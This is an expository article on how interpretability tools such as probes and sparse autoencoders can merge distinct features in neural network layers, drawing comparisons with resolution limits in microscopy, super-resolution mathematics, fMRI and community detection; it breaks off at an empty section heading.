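# Resolution limits of interpretability methods: when a tool merges distinct features

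## Features, readouts and what it means to tell two features apart

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside a trained neural network. A network passes an input, such as a sentence or an image, through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers. Researchers use interpretability tools on these lists to find which properties of the input the network represents, such as that the text is French or that the image contains a dog. These tools have limited resolution, so they can show two distinct properties as one. The cause may lie in the network, in how somebody reads it, or in how somebody built the tool, and each has a different remedy.

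### Features and directions

A layer's *activation vector* is the list of numbers it produces for one input. The length of the list, m, is the layer's *width*, typically thousands in language models, and each position belongs to one *neuron*. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" to list some of what a good representation should make available: the text is about tennis, mentions Novak Djokovic, mentions Rafael Nadal, describes an event in England, and describes a decisive victory. Every feature has a value on every input, usually 0 when the property is absent and positive when it is present. The number of features, n, is probably far larger than m, but only a few apply to any one text. An input is *k-sparse* if at most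 k of the n features are active on it.

Researchers use the word "feature" inconsistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it can refer to neurons, directions or components of circuits (subnetworks that carry out some behaviour), among other things. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace the confusion to mixing two aspects of a representation that philosophers keep separate: its content, the thing in the world it stands for, and its vehicle, the internal signal that carries the content. The content sense is the useful one for questions about merging, because if "feature" meant whatever a tool finds, no tool could ever merge two features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) define a feature as a function from input texts to numbers, which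 exists whether or not any network represents it.

Most work on the subject assumes that layers store features in a particular way, and this assumption goes by the name of the *linear representation hypothesis*. It gives each feature i a fixed vector wᵢ, its *feature direction*, and holds that the activation vector h is approximately the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value fᵢ of its feature:

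h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

The vector for the headline would then be a tennis vector plus a Djokovic vector plus a Nadal vector, and so on. Only this last step is linear. The features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out. The support for the hypothesis is mainly empirical. Researchers have found that concepts such as the language of a text, attributes of entities and specific landmarks behave this way, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) notes.

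A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents n features and n is greater than m, some of their directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*. This causes *interference*, where a reading taken along one feature's direction also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. There are known lower bounds on the overlap for a given n and m. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and found that superposition appears once the features are sparse enough, since rare features are seldom active together and so seldom interfere. Superposition would also account for *polysemantic neurons*, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. Inferring superposition from polysemantic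 neurons is weaker, because a neuron can mix features for other reasons.

### Readouts

A *readout* is any procedure that estimates feature values from an activation vector. The simplest kind is a linear readout, which computes a fixed weighted sum of the activations, sometimes plus a constant.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a concept named in advance. To build one for French, a researcher runs French and non-French texts through the network, records the activations at some layer, and fits the classifier to separate the two groups. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the method flourished in 2016–2019, when researchers used it to test whether activations carried information such as a word's grammatical category or the length of the sentence.

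A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network trained without labels. Its encoder converts each activation vector into a long code consisting mostly of zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions from a learned *dictionary*. Each entry of the code is a *latent* and corresponds to one dictionary direction. Researchers look at the inputs on which a latent is active and try to work out what it represents. SAEs build on decades of work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers were using them to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Unlike a probe, which gets its definition of the feature from labels, an SAE has to find both the features and their directions from the activations alone, so it can go wrong in more ways.

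### When two features count as resolved

Garg and colleagues give a definition of successful reading that extends easily to pairs. A readout g *recovers* feature i to tolerance ε over a set S of inputs if

|g(h(x)) − fᵢ(x)| < ε for every input x in S.

Two features are *resolved* when a stated kind of readout recovers each one's value, to a stated tolerance, over a stated set of inputs S. A claim that omits any of these qualifications is hard to check, and the set of inputs is the easiest to forget. S must include inputs on which the two features have different values. Otherwise, a single readout that returned the same number for both features would pass without distinguishing them.

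Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on word lists drawn from a large text corpus and found that the directions for "Christmas" and "December" are aligned, so the presence of one word raises the reading for the other. This interference helps on ordinary text because the two words tend to occur together. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives "Christmas in July" as an example of an input where it stops helping. A readout that relies on "December" to detect "Christmas" can do well on a typical sample and still not separate the two.

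Many experiments replace the worst-case tolerance with an average. The usual score is the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the readout) / (variance of the feature).

A readout with R² = 1 is perfect, and one with R² = 0 does no better than guessing the feature's average value every time. Because R² is an average over inputs, a readout can score well while failing on rare inputs, which the worst-case definition does not allow. The difference is large for linear readouts. Vompa shows that the width must grow roughly as k² for a guarantee that covers every k-sparse input at once, while growth in proportion to k is enough for a guarantee that holds with high probability for any one fixed set of active features.

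### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to do by hand. The layer has a single dimension, so m = 1, and must carry two features. Each feature is on (value 1) with probability p and off (value 0) otherwise, independently of the other. Their directions are +1 and −1, so the layer shows

h = f₁ − f₂.

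One way to read this number is with a ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU(h) estimates f₁, and ReLU(−h) estimates f₂. The alternative is the best linear readout, which for f₁ works out as p + h/2. With p = 0.01 the possibilities are these:

| Features on | How often | h | ReLU reading of f₁ | Best linear reading of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
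| neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| f₁ only | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| f₂ only | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | −0.49 |
| both | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The ReLU readout is exact in three rows and wrong in the last, where it reports both features as off. That row has probability p², and the squared error there is 1, so the mean squared error for each feature is p². The variance of a feature that is on with probability p is p(1 − p). Therefore

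R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p),

which is about 0.99 at p = 0.01 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear readout of h can account for at most half of the variance of either feature, because both features contribute equally to the variance of h. This is true however rare the features are, so lowering p doesn't help. Even without the row in which both features are on, a linear readout could not recover f₁ exactly, because it would have to return 0 at h = −1, 0 at h = 0 and 1 at h = 1, which no straight line does. The line with the smallest maximum error is off by 1/4 at all three points.

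The figure of one half applies to reading a feature's value, but detecting whether the feature is present can be easier. Declaring f₁ present whenever the linear reading exceeds 0.25 gives the right answer in the same three rows as the ReLU. Thresholds help less in larger layers, where interference from many features adds up. Garg and colleagues show that their lower bound on the width needed for linear reading also holds for linear classification of features that are either on or off.

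A network can reduce its error by storing two rare features in one dimension. If it gave the whole dimension to f₁ and treated f₂ as always off, its total expected squared error would be p. Sharing the dimension gives an error of 2p², which is lower whenever p is below one half and fifty times lower at p = 0.01. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, with active values spread between 0 and 1, and found that the networks switch abruptly to the +1/−1 arrangement once the features are sparse enough, given suitable relative importance. As the features become more common, the ReLU readout's R² falls to 0.89 at p = 0.1, equals the linear readout's at p = 1/3, and reaches zero at p = 1/2.

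### Three causes of a merge

In the last row of the table, the layer's activation is 0, just as when neither feature is on. This is a *collision*, where two different patterns of features produce the same activation vector. No readout of that layer can tell the patterns apart, because it receives the same input for both. Collisions become more common when features take graded values. For example, f₁ = 0.8 with f₂ = 0.3 gives the same h as f₁ = 0.5 alone. Shi and colleagues describe another collision in a plane, where three feature directions sit at 120 degrees to one another. A ReLU readout recovers any one of the three features perfectly when it is active alone. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, as it is when none is active.

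Whether a collision matters depends on the range of inputs. A readout can have an R² of 0.99 on a random sample and still fail whenever both features are present. The high R² is then no help to a user who cares about that combination.

The middle rows of the table show a failure of *access*, in which the information is present but the chosen kind of readout cannot extract it. The layer holds +1 for one feature and −1 for the other, and the ReLU extracts this difference, but the linear readout does not. The linear representation hypothesis can therefore hold even when linear reading fails, since h = f₁ − f₂ is a linear representation. Elhage and colleagues had described linear representations as making features linearly accessible. Garg and colleagues separate the two claims and show that linear accessibility requires a considerably wider layer. As Shi and colleagues note, a low score from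 a linear probe therefore does not establish that a feature is absent.

The table assumes that the reader of the layer already knows there are two features, with directions +1 and −1. In a real network, a tool has to infer this from the activations. A tool given only the values −1, 0 and 1 could explain them with two features in opposite directions, or with one feature that takes positive and negative values, like a scale from hot to cold. Both explanations reconstruct every activation exactly, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish them, but the second reports one feature where there are two. This is a failure of *identification*, which means the tool has learned the wrong directions or the wrong number of them.

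In general, activations alone don't determine a unique set of features. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, observe that if W is the matrix of feature directions, f is the vector of feature values and M is any invertible matrix of matching size, then Wf = (WM)(M⁻¹f). A different dictionary with different feature values therefore produces identical activations. Choosing between them requires another criterion, usually sparsity, which favors explanations in which few features are active at a time. But Peng and colleagues point out that if two features always occur together in the training data, nothing can disentangle them.

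Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates access from identification. On synthetic data with known directions, they gave the true dictionary to an algorithm that solves for the sparse code afresh on each input. It recovered the features almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from the training data. The same algorithm did poorly with a dictionary learned by an SAE. Since the layer and the reading procedure were the same in both runs, the poor result must have come from the learned directions.

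When two features are strongly correlated, a tool may lack the evidence to separate them, but the network may also have merged them itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that correlated features sometimes collapse into a single feature during training. Both cases look like one latent or one probe that responds to two things, but a better tool helps only if the layer represents the features separately.

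### Mixed neurons with nothing merged

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with feature 1 along the first, w₁ = (1, 0), and feature 2 along the second, w₂ = (0, 1). Each neuron responds to only one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), rounding 1/√2 to 0.71. Each feature alone now changes both neurons' activations, so anyone inspecting the neurons one at a time would call both polysemantic.

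Yet the layer has lost nothing. The two directions are still perpendicular, so they do not interfere, and two weighted sums return the exact values on every input, including inputs where both features are on:

f₁ = 0.71 h₁ + 0.71 h₂ and f₂ = −0.71 h₁ + 0.71 h₂.

The apparent merge here comes entirely from treating the neurons as the feature directions. This is an error of identification, not a collision or a difficulty of access. Shi and colleagues use this case to explain why they define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, which a rotation leaves unchanged, rather than by how neurons respond.

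The first neuron of the rotated pair has the value 0.71(f₁ − f₂), which matches the one-dimensional layer of the earlier example apart from scale. This value is zero when both features are on, so someone who could see only this neuron might conclude that the network cannot represent the combination. But the second neuron has the value 1.41 in that case, so the layer does represent it. A collision in one neuron, or in any other partial view of a layer, is therefore not necessarily a collision in the whole layer.

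## Resolution limits of earlier scientific instruments

Other sciences have long used instruments and methods that merge distinct things, and in some of these sciences researchers have worked out when the merging begins and how to overcome it. The causes vary. A microscope loses detail before the light reaches the camera, while a program that finds communities in a graph can merge two of them even though it has the whole graph.

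### Light microscopy

A lens cannot focus the light from a single molecule to a point. Because light is a wave, it spreads out as it passes through the lens, and the molecule appears as a blurred spot a few hundred nanometres wide. The shape of this spot is the microscope's *point-spread function*. Two molecules whose spots overlap too much look like one. In the 19th century Ernst Abbe derived the smallest separation at which a microscope can show two details apart:

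d = λ / (2NA).

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Lord Rayleigh's criterion, 0.61λ/NA, is slightly stricter and requires the centre of one spot to lie on or beyond the first dark ring around the other. For green light of 550 nm and a very good lens with an NA of 1.4, Abbe's formula gives 550/2.8 ≈ 196 nm and Rayleigh's gives about 240 nm. Most proteins are only a few nanometres across. Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* (2014) recounts that biologists therefore assumed an optical microscope could show the contours of a cell but that its proteins would always remain a blur.

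In *Breaking the diffraction resolution limit by stimulated emission* (1994), Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed a way past the limit, known as STED. It applies to fluorescence microscopy, in which researchers attach fluorescent molecules to the parts of a cell they want to see and make them glow with a laser. The laser lights up a spot of the usual blurred size, but a second beam stops the molecules in the outer part of the spot from fluorescing, so only those near the centre still glow. Researchers know where the centre is and scan it across the specimen to build up an image. Hell and Wichmann expected to resolve 35 nm. Six years later, the experiment in *Fluorescence microscopy with diffraction resolution barrier broken by stimulated emission* produced a glowing spot 90–110 nm across. Abbe's formula still describes how tightly each beam can focus, but STED gets past the limit by changing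 which molecules emit light.

The other method, single-molecule localization, finds the centre of each blurred spot without reducing the blur. Eric Betzig first used it in 2006, and he shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hell and William Moerner. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014), he switched on a small subgroup of the fluorescent proteins in a sample, with more than 0.2 µm between neighbours, and took a picture. He repeated this with new subgroups until he had about a thousand pictures, then computed a sharp position for every blurred spot and overlaid the results.

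A centre can be far more precise than the spot is wide because each photon is a separate measurement. Photons from one molecule land around its true position with a standard deviation s, which is about 100 nm for a spot 220 nm wide. The average of N such positions has a standard error of

s / √N,

so 400 photons locate the molecule to 5 nm and 10,000 photons locate it to 1 nm. *Eight years of single-molecule localization microscopy* gives this formula for the case of negligible background light. In plant cells the background is often too strong to ignore, and *Stochastic Optical Reconstruction Microscopy Imaging of Microtubule Arrays* uses a longer formula with terms for the background and for the camera's pixel size.

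The calculation assumes that all the photons came from one molecule. Suppose that two equally bright molecules sit 50 nm apart and glow at the same time. Their combined spot has a standard deviation of √(100² + 25²) ≈ 103 nm, only 3% more than for a single molecule. It also has a single peak, because two equal bell curves show separate peaks only when they are more than two standard deviations apart, here 200 nm. The average position of the photons is the midpoint, 25 nm from each molecule, but with 10,000 photons the calculated error is still about 1 nm. Collecting more light reduces the calculated error without bringing the estimate closer to either molecule. If the two molecules light up in different pictures, each can be located to within about a nanometre, and the 50 nm gap is obvious.

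Even with good control over the switching, two molecules sometimes glow together. *MINSTED nanoscopy enters the Ångström localization range* describes a later technique that combines the two methods. In one test, 90% of the localizations had a spread below 4.2 nm. The researchers discarded the rest, suspecting that a second molecule or other background light had spoiled them.

### The mathematics of super-resolution

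A better calculation might use the 3% difference in width to separate the two molecules from a single picture. Candès and Fernandez-Granda (2012), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution*, work out when this is possible. They treat the object as a set of spikes on a line of length 1, each with an unknown location and an unknown positive or negative amplitude. The instrument records only the coarse part of the object, meaning its Fourier coefficients (the strength of each wave in it) up to a cut-off frequency f_c. The shortest wave it measures has length λ_c = 1/f_c, which corresponds to Abbe's limit.

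Infinitely many objects fit any such recording, so choosing between them requires an assumption. Candès and Fernandez-Granda choose the object whose amplitudes have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to favour a few isolated spikes. They prove that this recovers every location and amplitude exactly if the recording is free of noise and no two spikes are closer than 2λ_c (the proof also needs f_c to be at least 128). The user doesn't have to know how many spikes there are. *Super-Resolution of Point Sources via Convex Programming* (2015) lowered the required distance to 1.26λ_c, and simulations suggest the method starts to fail at about λ_c.

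The calculation finds positions with unlimited precision, but only for spikes already about one resolution length apart, so the resolution limit still partly applies. Single-molecule localization has the same restriction and gets around it by taking many pictures.

Close spikes are hard to resolve because they can cancel. A spike of +1 and a spike of −1 at a distance of λ_c/100 each have Fourier coefficients of size 1, but their combined coefficients are about 0.06 at the highest recorded frequency and smaller at all the others, so the recording is nearly the same as for an empty line. Larger clusters can cancel far more completely. Candès and Fernandez-Granda give an example in which the aim is to extend the recorded frequency range by only 5%, and the recording keeps about one part in 10¹⁵ of a certain pattern of at most 256 adjacent spikes. For a fourfold extension, 48 adjacent spikes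 are enough for even worse cancellation, and this happens for a large family of patterns. Knowing in advance where the spikes are wouldn't help, because any noise would drown out what is left of them.

Sparsity alone is therefore not enough, and it matters how the few active elements are arranged. Noise makes the dependence sharper. Let the super-resolution factor, SRF, be the ratio between the resolution that a user wants and the resolution of the recording. When the spikes satisfy the separation condition, Candès and Fernandez-Granda prove that

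error ≤ constant × SRF² × noise.

Recovering detail four times finer, a super-resolution factor (SRF) of 4, can multiply the effect of the noise by 16. *Super-Resolution from Noisy Data* (2012) finds the same scaling, with high probability, for random noise. In 1992, David Donoho studied a looser condition that allows up to ℓ spikes in a short interval. Candès and Fernandez-Granda summarize his result as showing that the error, measured slightly differently, can then grow as SRF to the power 2ℓ + 1. Each extra spike in the cluster multiplies this by SRF², or 16 in the example. Donoho showed that recovery was possible in principle but did not provide a practical algorithm.

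The assumption that every amplitude is positive can replace separation, because it rules out the cancellation in the example. Earlier proofs cited by Candès and Fernandez-Granda show that 2k + 1 Fourier coefficients then determine k spikes in a finite signal. These results concern instruments that lose all fine detail. Compressed sensing, a related theory, gives much stronger guarantees for measurements that sample a signal more evenly.

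### Brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in neural activity. It records one number for all the neurons in each small block of brain tissue, called a voxel. Logothetis (2008), in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, looked at the 300 most cited cognitive fMRI studies and found an average voxel volume of 55 mm³. He estimates that a voxel of this size contains 5.5 million neurons, at least 22 billion synapses and 220 km of axons.

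Logothetis's figure of 5.5 million neurons per voxel is probably too high. He also gives a density of 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, which would put 1.1 to 1.65 million neurons in his 55-cubic-millimetre voxel. The larger figure equals 55 times 100,000, the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortical surface. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* gives a much lower estimate, about 40,000 neurons for a typical voxel 3 mm wide in the primary visual cortex (V1), and the difference in voxel size is too small to explain the gap. On any of these estimates, a voxel averages over tens of thousands of neurons or more.

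V1 was a natural place to test what information the averaging destroys, because its neurons respond to lines at particular orientations and those with the same preference sit together in columns narrower than a voxel. A voxel should therefore contain columns of every kind and respond about equally to all orientations. In 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong found that some voxels had a slight bias towards one orientation. A linear classifier that combined these biases across V1 could identify which orientation a person was looking at.

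Weak biases across voxels add up quickly. If a voxel's average responses to two orientations differ by 0.2 standard deviations of its noise, guessing the orientation from that voxel alone is right about 54% of the time. With 100 such voxels and independent noise, the combined difference is 0.2 × √100 = 2 standard deviations, and accuracy rises to about 84%.

Kamitani and Tong first attributed the bias to orientation columns: if a voxel happens to contain slightly more columns of one kind than another, its average response should lean that way. The classifier would then be picking up structure finer than a voxel. *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* offers a coarser explanation. The test patterns are stripes inside a window, and the stripes meet the window's edge differently at different orientations. This changes how strongly the pattern stimulates whole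 regions of V1, and a classifier can use these regional differences even if the columns contribute nothing. Smaller voxels mix fewer columns, so a signal from columns should grow as voxels shrink, while a regional signal should stay the same. The researchers found no sign of columns with either 2 mm or 0.9 mm voxels.

Other experiments suggest that orientation decoding does not depend entirely on a smooth regional map. Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, found 2 mm voxels with opposite preferences mixed within a small patch of V1, and either group was enough to decode orientation. A smooth regional map would not predict this. *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* reports that decoding also works for patterns that combine several orientations and lack strong differences in overall form. These results are compatible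 with the earlier findings if regional differences supply most of the signal and finer-scale differences supply the rest, though whether the finer part comes from columns is not settled.

Researchers disagreed about what the classifier had measured, and its accuracy, which no one disputed, could not settle the question. Logothetis similarly argues that pattern classifiers in general may detect voxels selective for two different attributes, but that this does not imply two different populations of neurons.

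Adaptation is another way to detect distinct groups of neurons within a voxel. Researchers show the same stimulus repeatedly until the response falls, then change one property of it. If the response recovers, some neurons in the voxel presumably distinguish the old stimulus from the new one. This inference assumes that the recovery comes from neurons tuned to the changed property, and Logothetis describes a case where that assumption failed. After people watch motion in one direction, a still image appears to drift the other way, and V5, a motion area, responds more strongly to it. Researchers took this as evidence of neurons tuned to direction. In a later study, participants did a second visual task that kept their attention equal across conditions, and the difference disappeared. Human V5 may well contain such neurons, as monkey V5 does, but the extra response had come from attention.

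### Communities in graphs

In community detection the data are complete from the start. A community is a group of nodes in a graph with many links among themselves and few to the rest, such as a circle of friends in a social network. A popular way to find communities is to search for the division of the graph with the highest *modularity*, defined as

Q = Σ [ l_s / L − (d_s / 2L)² ],

where the sum runs over the communities. L is the number of links in the graph, l_s is the number inside community s, and d_s adds up the links of each node in s. The first term is the fraction of links that fall inside the community, and the second is the fraction one would expect if the same nodes were linked at random.

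Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that the division with the highest modularity (Q) can merge plainly distinct groups. Their example is a ring of 30 cliques, each made of five nodes all linked to each other, with a single link joining each clique to the next. Dividing the graph into its 30 obvious communities gives Q = 0.876. Merging the cliques into 15 neighbouring pairs gives Q = 0.888, so a perfect search for the highest Q returns the pairs.

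Each clique has 10 internal links, so with the 30 connecting links L = 330, and d_s = 22. Merging two neighbours makes the link between them internal, which adds 1/L = 0.0030 to Q. It also raises the penalty by 2 × 22² / (2L)² = 242/L² = 0.0022. The gain shrinks as 1/L and the penalty as 1/L², so in a large enough graph merging always increases Q. For five-node cliques the threshold is 22 cliques. Adding more cliques on the far side of the ring can therefore cause two neighbours to be merged even if neither has changed.

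In general, two communities joined by one link, and each joined by one link to the rest of the graph, merge when each has fewer than √(L/2) internal links. For communities with more links between them the limit can be as high as L/4. A user who finds a community with fewer than √(2L) internal links therefore has to suspect that it is a combination of smaller ones. Fortunato and Barthélemy tested this on five real networks by maximizing modularity again inside each community they had found:

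| Network | Communities at highest modularity | After splitting each one |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 9 | 57 |
| *E. coli* gene regulation | 27 | 76 |
| Electronic circuit | 11 | 70 |
| Social network | 10 | 21 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | 4 | 15 |

All the smaller groups still counted as communities by modularity's definition, although the finer divisions had lower total scores. The researchers warn that splitting in this way does not guarantee finding the right groups. They also looked at a graph of 409,687 Amazon products, which others had divided into 1,684 communities. They estimated that over 95% of those communities were below the limit of about 2,200 internal links for a graph of that size.

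Repeated splitting works on the ring of cliques. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) ran a hierarchical method on a ring of 24 five-node cliques, where merging the cliques into pairs raises modularity (Q) from 0.8674 to 0.8712. The first round of splitting left several cliques merged, and the second separated all of them. Another remedy is to change the score. The Constant Potts Model compares the density of each community with a threshold that the user chooses, so the comparison doesn't depend on the size of the whole graph. Vincent Traag and colleagues proved that this model is "resolution-limit-free", meaning roughly that its communities stay the same when the rest of the graph is removed. But as *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out, a method that returns every connected piece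 of the graph as one community also meets this definition, and it would merge the entire ring.

### A complete recording of a microprocessor

Observing every part of a system separately may still not reveal how the system works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip of an early Atari game console. Their simulation gave the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their conclusions.

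Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. Those 186 carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that one game happened to need and the others did not, though by the usual reasoning in lesion studies some of them would count as Donkey Kong transistors. Some transistors also responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing memory. The signals were real, but they did not show how the chip processes information, which an electrical engineering student would explain in terms of registers,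 adders and the instructions that control them.

The researchers had an exact, separate record of every transistor, so their errors came from what they tested and how they interpreted the results, not from blurring. They tested only three games, a narrow range of behaviour, and "needed for Donkey Kong" is a poor description of what an adder does. Jonas and Kording think that controlling the exact code running on the chip would have made the lesions more informative, and that a researcher who already knew about adders could have looked for one. They also recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are known before relying on them for brains.

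### The comparison with neural networks

Interpretability researchers have access to data more like that in the microprocessor study than in microscopy. They can copy every activation exactly as the network computed it and rerun the network on any input. No lens or voxel size limits these measurements, so when a tool merges two features, the cause is the overlap of their directions inside the network or the analysis itself.

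Two proteins 50 nm apart remain separate in the cell even when a microscope blurs them together, but overlap inside a network can affect the network itself. If two patterns of features produce the same activations in a layer, any later part of the network that depends on that layer alone cannot tell them apart. An interpretability tool's failure to separate them in that layer then reflects a limit of the network rather than of the tool.

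Microscopists can also measure the point-spread function, so they know what the image of a single molecule should look like. The theorems of Candès and Fernandez-Granda likewise assume that the instrument's effect is known. A sparse autoencoder must also learn the feature directions, so guarantees of this kind don't apply to it.

Noise still matters even when the recording is exact. The sum of feature directions only approximates the activation vector, and the remainder acts as noise in any analysis based on that sum. This noise most affects features whose directions overlap strongly, much as noise most affects spikes that are close together.

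Community detection is the closest parallel to an interpretability tool that learns its own categories. Maximising modularity can merge distinct cliques even with complete data and a perfect search, because the merged answer scores higher. A sparse autoencoder could likewise merge distinct features, however much data or training it gets, if its training objective favours a merged latent.

Betzig's remedy also has a counterpart in interpretability. Instead of switching molecules on at different times, a researcher can look for inputs that activate one feature without the other, such as a text about "Christmas in July" to separate Christmas from December. This is often easier than in microscopy because anyone can write the text, but it works only if the features can occur separately.

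## How many features a layer can keep distinct

When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions have to overlap. Some limits on telling features apart therefore follow from geometry alone. Others depend on which features occur together and how the network uses them.

### The least possible overlap

Take n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n greater than m. The overlap between two of them is their dot product wᵢ · wⱼ, which is 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are opposite. Shi and colleagues derive the smallest possible total overlap from the n × n matrix of all these dot products. Each direction's product with itself is 1, so the diagonal of the matrix adds up to n, and so do its eigenvalues. At most m eigenvalues can differ from zero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. If m numbers add up to n, their squares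 have the smallest sum when each number is n/m, and that sum is n²/m. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum as its squared eigenvalues, so they add up to at least n²/m. Subtracting n for the diagonal leaves

Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m,

where the sum runs over all i ≠ j and so counts each pair twice.

Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have overlaps of −1/2, so the squared overlaps over all six ordered pairs add up to 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, which equals 3(3 − 2)/2. In a regular pentagon, each direction has two others at 72 degrees (overlap 0.309) and two at 144 degrees (overlap −0.809). The squared overlaps add up to 1.5 for each direction and 7.5 in all, which equals 5(5 − 2)/2. No other arrangement of the same number of directions in a plane has a smaller total.

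The largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average one. Dividing the total by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs therefore gives a limit on the worst pair, the Welch bound:

max |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

The three directions meet this bound exactly, at 0.5. For five directions in a plane, the bound is 0.61, but no arrangement achieves it. Among any five lines through a point in a plane, two are at most 36 degrees apart, so they overlap by at least 0.81.

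In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and a million features, the Welch bound is only 0.032, and adding more features barely changes it. But the squared overlaps of one direction with all the others add up to 999 on average. Even if every pair is almost perpendicular, the total interference is very large, so the layer is usable only if few features are active at once.

### Collisions

The three directions at 120 degrees are enough to show what a layer loses. Suppose the features are never negative, and a readout takes the dot product of the activation vector with each direction and applies a ReLU:

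| Feature values | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first and last rows are the cases described earlier. The readout is exact for a single active feature at any strength, while three equally active features produce the same activation vector as no active features. In the second row, the readout reports both features at half strength, but a better readout could correct this. The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and each point in a wedge can be made by scaling and adding its two bordering directions in exactly one way. The activation vector therefore determines the features' values if at most two are active.

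Two patterns collide when the differences between their feature values, each multiplied by that feature's direction, sum to zero. Here, changing all three values by the same amount leaves the activation vector unchanged, so 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 give the same vector as 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Any layer with more features than dimensions has collisions, but the colliding patterns may need more active features than real inputs have. Two k-sparse patterns differ in at most 2k features. If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, then no two k-sparse patterns collide.

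Training can also limit the collision to a rare combination of features, where it does little harm. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that, when features are equally important and equally sparse, the best combination to lose is the one in which all of them are active. If three independent features are each active on 1% of inputs, all three are active together on one input in a million.

### Room for exponentially many directions

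The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with its width, m. If every coordinate of each direction is chosen at random as +1/√m or −1/√m, the overlap of two directions is a sum of m random terms of size 1/m, which mostly cancel. The chance that this overlap exceeds ε in size is at most 2exp(−mε²/2). A set of n directions has fewer than n²/2 pairs, so if n is at most exp(mε²/4), the chance that any pair exceeds ε is below 1, and some choice of directions must keep every overlap within ε. For ε = 0.1, this guarantees about 22,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 8,000.

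Even when every pair of directions overlaps only slightly, different patterns of active features can produce the same sum. Eleven directions can each overlap the other ten by −0.1 and still add up to zero, as the three directions in the plane do. A limit of 0.1 on every overlap therefore permits a collision when eleven features are active. It rules out collisions between patterns of up to five active features each, because any ten directions within that limit are linearly independent. Random directions are unlikely to include such a group of eleven, but a trained network's directions are not random.

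Interference builds up even without exact cancellation. In the layer with a million features, a typical overlap is about 0.03. If 50 other features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the interference is typically 0.03 × √50 ≈ 0.2. With 1,000 active, it is about 1, which is as large as the signal.

Precision also limits how many features a layer can keep distinct. A single number with unlimited precision could hold any number of features, for example by giving each one its own decimal places. Shi and colleagues note that if each activation lies between −R and R and nobody can distinguish values closer than δ, a layer of m neurons has at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable states. With a range of −1 to 1 and steps of 0.01, a layer of 1,000 neurons can hold about 7,650 bits. Specifying which 50 of a million features are on takes about 780 bits, so this limit leaves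 plenty of room for sparse features. Specifying an arbitrary subset of the million would take a million bits, which no arrangement of directions could fit into the layer. Noise has a similar effect, because two patterns can't be told apart when their activation vectors differ by less than the noise.

### What toy models learn

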